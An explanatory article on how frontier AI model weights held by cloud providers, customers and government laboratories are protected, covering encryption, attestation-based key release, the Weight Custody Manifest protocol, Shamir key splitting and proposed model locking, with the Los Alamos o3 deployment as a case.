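# Custody and access arrangements for frontier AI model weights held by third parties

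## What model weights are, who holds them, and what custody and access mean

Custody and access arrangements for AI model weights are the contracts, laws and technical measures that determine who may keep a copy of a model and what they may do with it. The weights are the numbers that a model acquires in training. Anyone who has both the weights and the model's code in readable form can run the model, with or without the consent of the developer, the company that trained it. Developers usually mean to keep the weights of their most capable ("frontier") models secret, but they may still place copies with others. Cloud companies keep some, and since 2025 an American nuclear weapons laboratory has kept one on its own supercomputer. A custodian is a party other than the developer that has a copy on its premises or machines. The subject is difficult largely because a custodian that can run a model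 is often close to being able to take it.

### A file of numbers

A language model converts text into numbers, multiplies and adds them in a fixed order, and converts the result back into text. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by. For example, a single unit with inputs of 2 and 3 and weights of 0.5 and −1 outputs 2 × 0.5 + 3 × (−1) = −2. With weights of 1 and 1, the same inputs give 5. A real model has a vast number of these units arranged in layers, and each layer feeds the next. Training is the long and expensive process of adjusting the weights until the final outputs are useful. Inference is running the finished model on new input. The model's architecture specifies which numbers to multiply with which, and a thief would need it as well as the weights to run the model.

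Engineers also call the weights parameters, and they use the number of parameters as a measure of a model's size. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by a security company and the developer of the Claude models, gives a range of hundreds of billions to a few trillion for the largest models of the time. The size of the file follows by multiplication:

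file size = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

One trillion parameters stored at one byte each take up one terabyte (10¹² bytes). Using two bytes per parameter gives more precision but doubles the file to two terabytes, while using half a byte shrinks it to 500 gigabytes with some loss of accuracy.

AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) says that weights files can run to terabytes, yet copying them would be trivial for someone with unthrottled access. A terabyte fits on a pocket-sized portable drive, and sending it over a connection that carries a billion bits per second takes about two and a quarter hours. At a million bits per second, the same transfer takes about three months, so some security plans cap the data that can leave a building.

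A running model's weights are held in the memory of the chips that do its computation. One Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a one-terabyte model needs at least thirteen, each holding part of the weights. In practice, a single copy of a large model is spread across a rack of connected hardware.

### Why a copied file differs from a stolen object

When someone steals model weights by copying the file, the developer still has an identical file and its service keeps running as before. Because nothing is missing, an inventory check won't reveal the theft. The developer has to learn of it from a record of an unusually large transfer, an informant, or the model's appearance on someone else's machines, and may never learn of it at all.

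Getting the file back does not restore the developer's exclusive control either. A custodian can return the drive, delete the file in front of witnesses and still have a second copy, which no inspection of the first drive can rule out. The developer can suspend an abusive customer or block a dangerous request on its own service, but it cannot do so for a copy on a stranger's hardware. Whoever holds that copy can also train the safeguards out of the model.

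Extra copies of the weights can also arise without theft. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that insecure backups may expose weights that are otherwise well protected. They also point out that an operator can use a cloud company's tools for managing customers' machines to shut down a service or to duplicate it. An honest custodian may therefore hold more copies than it realizes, and each one needs the same protection as the first.

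None of this matters for models whose weights the developer has published. *Argonne Unveils AI Inference Service for Research Community* (Jamison, 2026) reports that Argonne National Laboratory, a US Department of Energy research centre, offers scientists Google's Gemma, Meta's Llama and OpenAI's GPT-OSS models on its own computing facility. Anyone can download those weights, so Argonne doesn't have to keep them secret for the developers. By publishing them, the developers also gave up any practical way to take the models back.

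### Encryption and keys

The basic protection for closed weights is encryption, which uses a short secret number called a key to scramble a file so that it looks like noise to anyone without the key. AES, the most widely used cipher for stored files, uses keys of up to 256 bits (32 bytes). A 256-bit key has 2²⁵⁶ (roughly 10⁷⁷) possible values, too many for any computer to try.

With encryption, a developer has to guard a 32-byte key instead of a terabyte of weights. It can leave the encrypted file with a party it hardly trusts, as long as the key stays somewhere else. But the key is short enough to write on a slip of paper, and anyone who obtains it along with any copy of the encrypted file, even an old one, has the model.

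Engineers distinguish data at rest, in transit and in use. Data at rest is stored on a drive, and the owner encrypts it first. Data in transit moves over a cable or on a device someone carries; the sender encrypts it and the receiver decrypts it. Banks and hospitals routinely encrypt data in both states.

Data is hardest to protect while it is in use. To compute 2 × 0.5, a processor needs the 0.5. A scrambled version of that number would give a scrambled answer, and the error would spread through every later layer. Homomorphic encryption allows computation on numbers that stay encrypted, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged in June 2025 that it had not matured enough for the scale and speed of AI inference. Every working deployment that uses ordinary inference therefore has a readable copy of the weights in memory. A trusted execution environment, a part of a processor designed to keep its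 contents hidden from the machine's own operator, reduces the number of people who can see that copy but does not eliminate it.

### Six powers

"Having" a model can thus mean quite different things, and much confusion about these arrangements comes from treating them as one. It helps to separate six powers:

- to store: to keep a copy of the file, encrypted or readable;
- to decrypt: to turn an encrypted copy into readable weights, either with the key in hand or by getting a machine to use it;
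- to run: to put inputs through the model and receive its outputs;
- to alter: to change the weights, usually through further training;
- to copy out: to move a copy beyond the place where it is supposed to stay;
- to cut off: to end somebody else's use of the model.

Custody means storing a copy of the weights and being accountable for it. A thief who stores a copy is accountable to nobody, so he does not have custody. Access is the ability to use, inspect or alter the model, and it comes in degrees. A chatbot user has a little access, while an engineer who can read the weights in memory has nearly all of it. Control is the power to decide who gets access and to revoke it.

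The list covers what people are able to do. A cloud engineer who could copy the weights has that power, even if a contract forbids it and he never thinks of doing so. Contracts and laws determine what a custodian is permitted to do, and most of the risk lies in what custodians can do without permission.

Some of these powers give the holder others. A person who can decrypt the weights and has an ordinary network connection can also copy them out in usable form. But being able to run a model does not by itself let someone copy its weights. Millions of people run closed models through a website every day without receiving the weights. A rival can train an imitation on enough of a model's answers, though this yields much less than the weights themselves. Pattern Labs and Anthropic include defences against reverse-engineering a deployed model among the things an owner needs.

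Several parties can have the power to cut off access at the same time. A platform can close an account, a key holder can withhold the key, and a government can issue an order. In 2026, a US export control order led Anthropic to pull its Mythos and Fable models, according to *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* (Gold, 2026). These measures work only on copies that depend on the party taking them, so they cannot disable readable weights that someone has already copied to independent hardware.

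A party can also control weights without having access to them. For models with dangerous capabilities, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that the developer may want to seal the weights inside protected hardware from the start of training, so that its own staff cannot read them directly. The developer would still decide who uses the model.

### The main kinds of custodian

Cloud companies are the most familiar custodians, and they work in two ways. In the first, the developer rents drives and chips in the cloud company's building and uses its own software to build a service on them. In the second, the cloud company runs the model itself and sells the output to its own customers, as Amazon does with Bedrock, Google with Vertex AI and Microsoft with its Azure AI services.

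According to AWS's documentation page *Data protection*, Amazon's Bedrock team owns and operates one "Model Deployment Account" for each outside developer in each region where Bedrock is available. After a developer delivers a model, Amazon puts a "deep copy" of the developer's inference and training software in these accounts. The developer has no access to the accounts, so it cannot see Bedrock's logs, customers' prompts or the model's responses.

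This protects customers, as Amazon says. A bank that uses a model through Bedrock, for example, need not worry that the developer reads its questions. But the developer also cannot access the accounts that hold a copy of its most valuable asset, the weights, or read the logs. Since the accounts are regional, a model offered in several regions presumably exists in several copies. AWS does not explain there which of its staff, if any, could read the weights, or how a developer would withdraw a model.

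Customers are a second kind of custodian. A hospital or a defence ministry may refuse to send its data off-site, so the model has to run on its premises. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe deployments of this kind "without sharing the model with the customer", in which the customer's machines hold an encrypted file that only software approved by the developer can open. They propose the same approach for edge providers, companies that use smaller data centres close to users to reduce delay.

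A customer can have a private instance of a model while the cloud provider keeps custody of the weights. Sandia National Laboratories, one of the three American nuclear weapons laboratories, gave its staff a chatbot for sensitive but unclassified questions. Sandia's *SandiaAI chat* explains that the laboratory set up its own instance of ChatGPT in its own "box" on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, rather than just buying a corporate licence. The machines are still Microsoft's, so Microsoft is the custodian of the weights, and Sandia can only run them and perhaps stop its own staff from doing so.

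Governments can also be custodians, holding weights on their own computers. The clearest public example is at Los Alamos. Other possible custodians include a foreign data centre or a neutral party that holds a copy in escrow and releases it only when a stated event occurs.

### OpenAI's model at Los Alamos

Los Alamos National Laboratory designed the first atomic bombs and still looks after part of the American nuclear arsenal. On 30 January 2025 it announced an agreement with OpenAI to install the company's latest "o-series" reasoning models on Venado, the laboratory's newest supercomputer (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025). Reasoning models work through a problem in steps before they answer. The laboratory planned to move Venado to a classified network afterwards and share it with researchers from Sandia and Lawrence Livermore, the other two American nuclear weapons laboratories.

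OpenAI gave its own account the same day in *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025), saying it would work with Microsoft and deploy "o1 or another o-series model". For the nuclear security work, it promised a "careful and selective review of use cases" and advice on AI safety from its researchers with security clearances. That gives OpenAI some say over how the laboratories use the model, but the company did not specify whether it could veto a use or what would happen if it and the laboratories disagreed.

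On 28 August, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) reported that Venado, a machine with 2,560 of Nvidia's combined processor-and-accelerator chips, had moved to a classified network earlier in the year and was now running o3. The laboratory listed the ageing of plutonium and safeguards against biological threats among the subjects of research. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA, 2025), the government agency that oversees the three laboratories, published nearly the same text but wrote "o-series" instead of "o3".

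None of these announcements describes how the weights reached the laboratory. Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (April 2026) reports that an OpenAI representative brought the weights of o3 in May 2025, in locked metal briefcases and with armed security. The journalist, Joshua Keating, visited the laboratory in January 2026 and does not name his source for this. The story is plausible, since he had spoken to the people who run the machine, but it rests on his report alone. OpenAI has not published the size of o3. If it is anywhere near a terabyte, the weights would have fit on one small drive, and the briefcases would have been used for security rather than because of bulk.

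Vox also reports that the laboratory's computers form a closed system, with no connection to the wider internet, and that researchers use it from their desks much as other people use a chatbot. OpenAI can suspend an ordinary customer remotely and immediately, but it has no remote connection to Venado, so it would have to ask someone at the laboratory to stop the model. The two parties' announcements don't discuss this limit or mention a contractual right to make such a request, though OpenAI may well have one.

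The laboratory and its overseers, for their part, showed how much power lies in the choice of network. Venado had spent its first year on open science, including work on materials and disease. When the laboratory moved the machine behind the classified barrier, according to Vox, a number of those projects lost the use of it. Nobody had touched the weights or the keys. (Keating dates the move to August, but Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Venado's Yearlong Voyage Powers Vital AI Science* (2025), from 8 May, already describes the machine as on its way to the classified network, so August may be the date of the announcement and not of the move.)

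### Who holds which power

The table shows who holds each of the six powers under four arrangements. Bedrock and Venado are working deployments, and their entries come from what their operators have published. The third column follows the design that Pattern Labs and Anthropic propose for a customer's premises. The fourth is the simplest arrangement, with an encrypted file in one place and its key in another. Any deployment of the third kind is in this state after the file is delivered and before the key is released. "Not stated" means that the published descriptions don't specify who holds the power, though someone may still hold it.

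| | Model on Amazon Bedrock | o3 on Venado | Closed model on a customer's machines | Encrypted copy, key elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Store | Amazon | Los Alamos | Customer | Custodian |
| Decrypt | Not stated | Not stated | Approved software inside protected hardware | Key holder, if it also has the file |
| Run | Amazon operates the model; its customers send questions | Researchers at three laboratories | Customer, through the approved software | Nobody, until file and key meet |
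| Alter | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Nobody; the custodian can only damage or delete its copy |
| Copy out | Not stated for Amazon; the developer cannot enter the accounts | Not stated | Nobody, if the design works | Custodian, in scrambled form only |
| Cut off | Amazon, as operator; the developer's means not stated | Not stated | Customer, by switching off; developer, if it controls the key | Key holder |
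| Described by | AWS | Los Alamos National Laboratory and OpenAI | Pattern Labs and Anthropic | Pattern Labs and Anthropic, as one stage of a deployment |

Most of the gaps are in the columns for the two systems that people use. An outsider can partly fill some of them by reasoning. Both models run, so readable weights must exist in the memory of Amazon's machines and of Venado, and if they arrived encrypted, something there can decrypt them. The laboratory can turn off its own computer. But an outsider cannot work out whether any employee of the custodian could copy the file, which is what a developer, or a government worried about theft, would most want to know.

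### Hard cases

A developer can divide a model's weights among several custodians so that none has all of them. The access each custodian has depends on how the developer divides the weights. A custodian that receives the first quarter of the layers in readable form has limited access: it can study and copy those weights, but it cannot run the model. This protection is weaker than it sounds, because someone who collected most of the layers might be able to train substitutes for the rest at a fraction of the original cost.

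A better way to divide a file is to mix it with noise. The weights file is a string of binary digits, W. The developer generates a random string, R, of the same length and gives it to one custodian. The other custodian gets W ⊕ R, which is W with its digits flipped wherever R has a 1. Neither string alone reveals anything about the contents of W, however much computing power its holder has. Together they can be used to recover the file, because flipping the same digits twice restores them: (W ⊕ R) ⊕ R = W. Each custodian therefore has custody of a terabyte of data but no access to the model. If no complete copy exists elsewhere, either custodian can also block everyone's access by withholding its string, a power the developer may not have intended to give.

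A custodian that holds the whole encrypted file but no key also has custody without access on the day of delivery. But it can make any number of copies without anyone noticing, and the original key will open each copy for as long as that copy exists. If the key leaks in five years, the developer can re-encrypt its own file under a new key, but the leaked key will still open the old copies. The developer therefore has to keep the key secret for as long as the model would be worth stealing. Models age quickly, so a five-year-old model may be worth little to a thief, but this is less reassuring for a model whose danger lies in particular knowledge, such as knowledge about pathogens.

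Fine-tuning can make it unclear who owns a model. It trains a finished model a little further on specialised data, which slightly changes some or all of the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that an organisation that adapts a base model with its own data may count as the model's owner. This is reasonable commercially, but it is a poor guide to protecting the original, because a full fine-tuned file runs by itself and contains nearly everything the first developer paid to create. A custodian allowed to copy out its own version can in effect copy out the original. It is therefore safer to treat any version that runs without the base model as a copy of the base model. Some adaptations are stored as a small separate file of corrections that does nothing without the original, so the customer can keep that file while the developer keeps its weights.

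The Los Alamos case shows how fine-tuning could complicate custody. Vox reports that the laboratory now uses records of more than a thousand nuclear tests as AI training data, but it does not report that anyone has used them to train o3. If the laboratory did fine-tune OpenAI's model on such records, the same weights would contain a company's trade secret and a government's military secrets. OpenAI could hardly take the weights back, and the laboratory could not claim them as wholly its own, so deleting them might be the only outcome both could accept.

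The last case is a technician who has no password or permission but stands next to the machine while it runs. By the definitions above, he has access if he could get at the weights, whether or not he is allowed to. On an ordinary server he probably could, because the weights are in memory in readable form and he can attach equipment to the machine or restart it under software of his choice. In the hardware that Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend, even the operating system cannot read the protected memory. For weights that need the two highest of five recognised security levels, they repeat a requirement that this protection also withstand physical attack. Whether the technician has access therefore depends on the machine's chips, and can change when a researcher finds a new way to attack them.

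## Encrypted weights and keys released only to approved machines

Encrypted weights cannot be used until a machine decrypts them. With key release, the developer, or a party acting for it, gives the key to a machine only after the machine has supplied evidence that it is running approved software on approved hardware. The key is sent in a form that the machine's operator cannot read. If the developer sent the key to the custodian's staff instead, the encryption would still protect the weights from outsiders, but not from the staff.

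### How a machine gets the key

The machine needs a trusted execution environment, which on a recent server processor can hold a whole virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system). Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* explains that the processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory and isolates it from the hypervisor, the program a cloud company uses to run many virtual machines on one server. An administrator who copies that memory gets unreadable data. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, from the research nonprofit MIRI, notes that the older Intel SGX and ARM TrustZone had little memory and required purpose-built software, while newer "confidential virtual machines" run ordinary programs.

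Isolation alone does not let the developer verify what software is running inside a protected virtual machine. A custodian could start one whose only program writes the weights to a disk. The hardware therefore also measures the software by computing a hash, a short number derived from the program's files that changes if even one character of the program changes. The hardware signs this measurement with its own private key to produce a document called an attestation. Anyone can check the signature against certificates from the chip's maker.

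Pattern Labs, which now calls itself Irregular, set out a reference design for key release with Anthropic in their 2025 white paper. In outline, it works like this:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and sends the file to the custodian, who can keep it on ordinary drives. The key goes to a key broker, a server that holds keys and decides who gets them.
2. The custodian starts the approved software in a trusted execution environment. The software creates a fresh pair of keys. Anyone may use the public key to encrypt a message, but only the private key, which stays in protected memory, can decrypt it.
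3. The hardware signs an attestation that contains both the measurement and the public key.
4. The broker verifies the signature and compares the measurement with the approved one. If they match, it encrypts the weights key with the public key and sends it back.
5. The software recovers the weights key, decrypts the weights inside the protected memory and loads the model.

The custodian's network carries all of these messages, so the custodian can record them, but it cannot decrypt the broker's reply without the private key, which is held in protected memory.

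Many systems add a layer called envelope encryption, in which one key encrypts the weights and a second key, which never leaves the broker, encrypts the first. The machine sends the encrypted first key to the broker, which decrypts it and sends it back. Pattern Labs and Anthropic write that opening the model then requires the broker's authorisation rather than knowledge of a key. The broker can log each request, and for a particularly risky model the developer can keep the broker offline until someone needs to load the weights.

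NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* divides the work between the model provider and the platform operator. The provider builds and signs the software image, encrypts the model and writes the release policy. The operator configures the firmware, assigns the accelerators (the chips that do most of the model's arithmetic, usually GPUs) and launches the virtual machine. The operator does most of the daily work but does not set the conditions for release. NVIDIA claims that this design lets a provider keep exclusive control of its weights and source code even on a customer's premises. However, NVIDIA is describing its own product, and the claim depends on the security of the hardware.

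### The Weight Custody Manifest

In September 2026 the company OPAQUE published a protocol for this situation, the Weight Custody Manifest (WCM). According to Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026), the release is a developer preview with a specification, a Python software kit and a public test suite. The specification has not reached version 1.0.

Most commercial services of this type have been designed to protect customers' data rather than model weights. Cohere's *Security Model* describes a service meant to keep the infrastructure provider, the model provider and Cohere itself from reading customers' prompts and answers. By contrast, Imran Siddique, OPAQUE's chief platform officer, told Help Net Security that "WCM protects the model from the customer". The same hardware can protect both. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, an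 essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that if weights are readable only inside the boundary that hides users' queries, a thief has to break the same protections to get either. The essay puts the chance that OpenAI and Anthropic will both launch such services by mid-2027 at about 70%, which is one person's forecast.

In the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, Siddique describes a manifest, a document that identifies a particular set of weights and states the conditions for unlocking them. It lists the measurements of approved serving software and the hardware evidence that a machine must supply. The developer and the custodian both sign it, so neither can change the terms without the other noticing. If the custodian added its own software to the list, or the developer added a new condition, the change would invalidate the other party's signature.

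The broker keeps the identifier of the manifest that the real parties agreed to and refuses any other. Checking signatures alone isn't enough, because anyone can write a manifest, invent a "builder" and a "custodian", and sign for both.

When a machine requests the key, the broker sends it a challenge, a new value that the broker will accept only once. The machine has to include the challenge in its attestation. Otherwise a custodian could record a good attestation, replace the software and then present the old attestation to get the key.

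An attacker could also have an unapproved machine request the weights key, forward the broker's challenge to an approved machine, and present the approved machine's attestation as its own. That attestation would pass the freshness and measurement checks. WCM blocks this attack by tying the attestation to a temporary public key generated by the approved machine, as in the general design above. The broker encrypts the weights key to this public key, so the unapproved machine can't decrypt it. Before encrypting the weights key, the broker also checks that the certificates trace back to a trusted manufacturer and haven't been revoked. If the policy requires evidence from the GPU as well as the main processor, the broker checks both.

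### Renewal and wiping

Once a machine has the key, the broker can no longer control the machine unless the software allows it to. WCM therefore makes authorisation temporary. The protected software must renew it at an interval the parties set. If a renewal does not arrive in time, the software must stop serving the model and wipe the key.

The renewal interval sets how long a custodian can keep using a model after the developer withdraws permission. If renewal is due every 24 hours, a developer that refuses the next one may wait almost a day for the model to stop. A five-minute interval shortens this delay, but a brief network failure at the broker then also stops a hospital's or ministry's service. A custodian that could slow the machine's clock could also lengthen the interval, so the Agentic AI Foundation's article recommends that deployment teams tie renewal to a suitable time source.

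Wiping memory also takes care, because deleting a variable in a Python program does not prove that its bytes are gone, as Siddique concedes. Once a model is running, the decrypted weights are also in the accelerators' memory, and erasing the key does not remove them. A sound implementation has to clear the key and the decrypted weights from memory. The encrypted file stays on the custodian's drives either way.

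Renewal is awkward for a closed network such as the one at Los Alamos. Either the broker has to be inside the network, where the custodian can observe it, or somebody has to carry renewals in. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) describes a related idea for chips called offline licensing. A chip receives a finite budget of computation and stops or slows down when the budget runs out, until its owner obtains a new licence. The licence can arrive on physical media, so the chip needs no internet connection. The paper cites an estimate that a version requiring only a firmware update could be ready within a year, but rates that version's resistance to tampering as low. The paper proposes offline licensing as a limit on training, but the same mechanism would suit a model that a government runs on a closed network, if the chip maker built it.

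### What the public test showed

Siddique ran the public example on his own computer with version 0.28.2 of the software kit. The program created a manifest, signed it with both keys and checked the signatures. It then made two requests, each with a fresh challenge. The first contained the approved measurement, and the broker released the key. The second contained a different measurement, to represent a modified serving program, and the broker refused because the measurement was not on the accepted list.

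The 91 accompanying conformance checks also passed. They cover manifest signatures, the release decision, custody while the model runs, and the lineage of derived models. Help Net Security reports 32, 37, 12 and 10 checks at the four levels.

The example used no protected hardware and no weights. The broker and the requesting machine ran in one ordinary Python process, the attestations were synthetic, and the key was a placeholder. The suite checks processor evidence against made-up certificate authorities and skips the cryptographic verification of GPUs. Siddique calls the run a self-test and says it is no substitute for independent certification. The results are good evidence that the release logic works as its designers intended, but no evidence that a real server would stop a determined custodian from extracting the weights.

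OPAQUE says it has also run the exchange on an Nvidia H100 and, separately, on AMD and Intel confidential servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. It also says two independent builds of the kit produced identical output across 5,948 files. Independent confirmation of the hardware runs would be stronger evidence than many more synthetic checks.

### Whom each party has to trust

In their white paper, Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe three parties. The model owner wants to hide the model's weights and architecture. The data owner, usually the customer, wants to hide its questions and the answers. The service provider supplies the machines and wants to assure the other two that it cannot see their secrets. In the paper's threat model, each party treats the others as possible attackers, and an attacker may control everything outside the trusted execution environment, including the host's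 operating system, the network and the storage.

All three still have to trust the hardware to isolate memory and keep its signing key secret. They also have to trust the program inside the protected environment, since it can read both the weights and the questions. The white paper therefore recommends that the parties share or publish the program's source code. A data owner that cannot inspect the program has to rely on the model owner's account of what it does with the data.

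Reading the source code is not enough, because the machine runs a compiled version. If the model owner compiles the program, the customer cannot be sure that the owner did not add a function that copies out the customer's data. If the service provider compiles it, the model owner has the same worry about the weights. The strongest remedy in the white paper is a reproducible build, in which each party compiles the same source and gets a bit-for-bit identical file. The parties can then compare hashes and agree on the measurement.

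*OpenPcc* (2026) criticises existing systems on related grounds. It finds the security of Google's Private AI Compute hard to verify because Google has neither opened the source nor offered a compiled version for inspection. It describes the Anthropic white paper as a high-level overview with no deployable implementation. The second criticism is fair and applies to everything in the white paper about weights, because the design is a list of principles and known dangers and is presented as one.

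### Processors and accelerators

A model runs mostly on accelerators, which are physically separate from the main processor. Protecting only the main processor would leave the weights readable on the accelerators.

Some accelerators, including the H100, can form their own trusted execution environment. In the simpler arrangement, only the accelerator can obtain the key, and the main processor passes it encrypted data that the processor cannot read. In the other, the main processor decrypts the weights in its own protected environment, then re-encrypts them and sends them to the accelerator. This requires two trusted environments, and a flaw in either could expose the weights.

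An accelerator without these features must rely on the main processor's protection. Either the hardware lets only the protected program use the accelerator, or the operator places the accelerator and an entire virtual machine inside the protected boundary, which exposes more software to attack. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that the connection is not fully secure, because data travels from the processor to the accelerator unencrypted. With any of these designs, the operator must also be unable to turn on the accelerator's debugging features, which could dump its memory.

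The white paper treats the accelerator as a single device and leaves the links between accelerators out of scope. This is a considerable omission for custody of a frontier model, which runs on many chips. The chips constantly exchange intermediate results while the model runs, and the weights may travel over some of those links during loading.

The slowdown comes mainly from encrypting traffic between the processor and the accelerator. A terabyte of weights is sent between them once, when the model loads, while a thousand-word question is only several kilobytes, so the slowdown while the model is answering should be modest. In 2024, Zhu and colleagues measured a slowdown of under 7% for most typical queries on Nvidia's H100 generation, falling to nearly zero for larger models and longer texts. Those models were small enough for one chip, so the figure is a poor guide to a model spread over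 a rack. Proving cryptographically which model produced an answer, without trusting the hardware, would slow the model by several orders of magnitude, according to MIRI.

### Where to put the broker

All these protections fail if the custodian can get the key from the broker by other means. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three locations.

The most convenient place to keep the keys is the cloud company's own key service, in the developer's account. But an attacker who takes over the developer's administrator account can edit the key policy to let themselves decrypt the weights without attestation. The cloud company also has physical and network access to the service.

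If the developer runs the key server itself, the cloud company has no role in releasing the keys. The developer then has to build a secure server, connect it over an outside network and verify attestations correctly. The white paper describes each of these tasks as difficult, with its own pitfalls.

The broker can also run inside the same protected environment as the model, so that the key never leaves it. According to the white paper, RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, the 2024 report that defined the five security levels, in effect requires this for the top two. This arrangement is hard to build, because some protected environments have no permanent storage for a key. It also seems to weaken the developer's control over access, so the level of protection that best resists a foreign intelligence service may not be the one that best preserves the developer's power to cut off a custodian.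 A developer with an outside broker can refuse the next key request, but when the key is already in the custodian's building, the developer can end access only if the approved software follows a renewal rule.

In Siddique's example of WCM, the custodian operates the key-release service. The white paper warns that the assurance fails if anyone other than the model owner controls the key server and only software policies protect it. Whoever runs the server could use the key directly after obtaining the encrypted weights. If WCM's custodian also stores the encrypted weights, the attestation checks restrain it only while it chooses to run them. The developer could run the key-release service instead, or the parties could ensure that no single party has the key.

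### Splitting a key among several parties

The first section described how to split a file into two strings that are both needed to recover it. Splitting only the key is much easier, since the key is 32 bytes long. In 1979, the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a better method, which lets some of the holders recover the key when others are missing. It relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line while one point does not.

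Suppose the secret is 7. The person who splits it picks a random slope, say 3, and works modulo 11, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 11:

f(x) = 7 + 3x (mod 11)

The secret is the value at x = 0. The shares are the values at 1, 2 and 3:

- f(1) = 10
- f(2) = 13, which leaves 2
- f(3) = 16, which leaves 5

Any two shares are enough to recover the secret. With the shares at 1 and 2, the slope is 2 − 10 = −8, which is 3 modulo 11, so the value at x = 0 is 10 − 3 = 7. The shares at 2 and 3 give a slope of 5 − 2 = 3 and a secret of 2 − 6 = −4, which is also 7 modulo 11. The shares at 1 and 3 are two steps apart and differ by 5 − 10 = −5, which is 6 modulo 11, so the slope is again 3 and the secret is 7.

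A single share reveals nothing about the secret. Someone who knows only that f(1) = 10 can fit a line to every possible secret. If the secret were 0, the slope would be 10; if it were 1, the slope would be 9, and so on for all eleven values. Because the slope was random, each secret remains as likely as before. A real system uses the same method with a modulus at least as large as the range of possible keys, and more computing power does not help the holder of one share.

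In a two-of-three scheme, the developer, the custodian and a government each hold one share of the key, and any two shares can decrypt the weights. The developer and the custodian do this in normal operation. If the developer goes bankrupt or loses its share, the custodian and the government can still decrypt the weights. However, they can also do so at any other time, and the developer has no veto. If the custodian operates in that government's territory, the government may be able to compel it to cooperate. The developer also cannot end access by destroying its own share.

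Other thresholds distribute the power differently. If all three shares are necessary, each party has a veto, but losing one share makes the copy permanently useless. A developer that wants a veto without requiring every share can hold two of four shares and set the threshold at three. It then needs either the custodian or the government, while those two together have only two shares. This version uses a quadratic curve instead of a straight line. The mathematics can accommodate almost any rule the parties agree on for who can act together.

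Holders can also refresh their shares. In the example, adding 4x to the function changes the shares to 3, 10 and 6 and leaves the secret at 7. A thief who stole the developer's old share of 10 and later obtained the custodian's new share, also 10, would compute the wrong secret, 10. Refreshing helps when a copy stays abroad for years, provided the parties destroy the old shares.

Splitting a key protects it only until the shares are combined, because anyone who sees the whole key can then use it without the holders' consent. Each holder should therefore send its share separately to a trusted execution environment, after checking the environment's attestation, and the whole key should exist only there. Splitting the key removes the broker as a single point of failure, but the machine that runs the model is still one.

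### Locking a model while it is in training

The arrangements described so far assume that the developer starts with readable weights, so a thief can bypass the custodian's protections by stealing the weights from the developer. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest training inside protected hardware, hardening the training servers, and destroying the readable copy after encrypting it.

Proposals for model locking go further by taking the deployment decision away from the developer. In Al Ramiah and colleagues' version, which draws on earlier work on secure hardware, a secure processor controls everything that enters or leaves an AI chip and by default encrypts any part of the weights that leaves. Researchers can train and test the model on those chips, but they cannot deploy it elsewhere until an oversight body supplies the decryption key. That body could be a national regulator, a treaty organisation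 or a consortium of safety evaluators. The scheme could also require several parties to authorise a release jointly, and split keys are well suited to this.

The advantage for custody is that nobody would hold a readable file that they could lose. A copy sent to a foreign data centre would be encrypted in the same way as the original. The key holder would decide which chips could decrypt it, and a developer pressed by a customer or a government to hand over the model could truthfully say that it was unable to.

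No such chips are on sale. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite an estimate that the mechanism needs one to five years of research, and they rate it as difficult to implement because it requires changes to the chip. Governments would also have to require large training runs to use it, and inspectors would have to check compliance, since developers have little reason to volunteer for a mechanism whose keys someone else holds.

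The paper also acknowledges that locking does not prevent misuse by the developer, which can run the model internally for any purpose the hardware allows. This may be acceptable to a government worried about theft or premature release, but it does not address the main danger for one that distrusts the developer, and the paper recommends combining locking with limits on training itself.

### Leaks through approved software

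A measurement identifies a program but does not show whether the program is safe. Siddique observes that if the approved software can export the weights, it can still do so after attestation. The broker will release the key to that software, as the policy directs.

Accidental leaks are more likely than deliberate ones. A serving program contains an operating system, a language interpreter and large code libraries, and an error in any of them might let an attacker run commands next to the decrypted weights. An attacker could also tamper with the tools that build the program. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a demonstration at the 2016 Black Hat security conference that tools for building Intel's protected programs were downloaded over an unencrypted web connection, so anyone on the network path could have replaced them.

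The white paper proposes making the program small, removing every unnecessary component, publishing the code and building it reproducibly. A loader that works for many models need not change often, and experts can examine it closely. This approach is good for a program of a few thousand lines but less convincing for a commercial model server, which engineers change continually to make it faster. Each change requires a new measurement and, ideally, a new audit.

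After engineers fix a flaw in an approved program, the flawed version still has a valid measurement, so a custodian can deliberately start it, obtain the key and exploit the flaw. The developer must therefore remove retired versions from the accepted list promptly. With WCM, that presumably requires a new manifest and a second signature from the custodian, who may have a reason to delay.

Even flawless software must return answers, and a customer can collect them to train an imitation of the model. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) pairs hardware protection with watermarks and model fingerprints to counter this kind of extraction, arguing that no single layer stops every threat. Limits on outgoing data also help prevent bulk theft of a file, whichever program sends it.

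### Dependence on the chip maker

The broker accepts an attestation because the chip maker vouches for the key that signed it. If the maker kept a copy of those keys, or a thief stole them, someone could forge an attestation for any software. An intelligence service that planted a flaw in the chip design would achieve a similar effect without forging anything. Neither the developer nor the custodian can inspect billions of transistors to rule this out, and a country without a chip industry has to rely on a foreign company's assurance.

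Outside review partly addresses this problem. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite the security company NCC Group's assessment of Amazon's claim that its own operators cannot access machines built on its Nitro system. For the highest security level, they repeat RAND's advice that developers employ experts to search for unknown flaws in the components that protect the weights. A release policy can also require evidence from two manufacturers, such as those of the processor and the GPU, so that a forger needs both signing keys. But the extra evidence does not protect against a flaw in memory protection if both chips handle readable weights and an attacker can target the weaker one.

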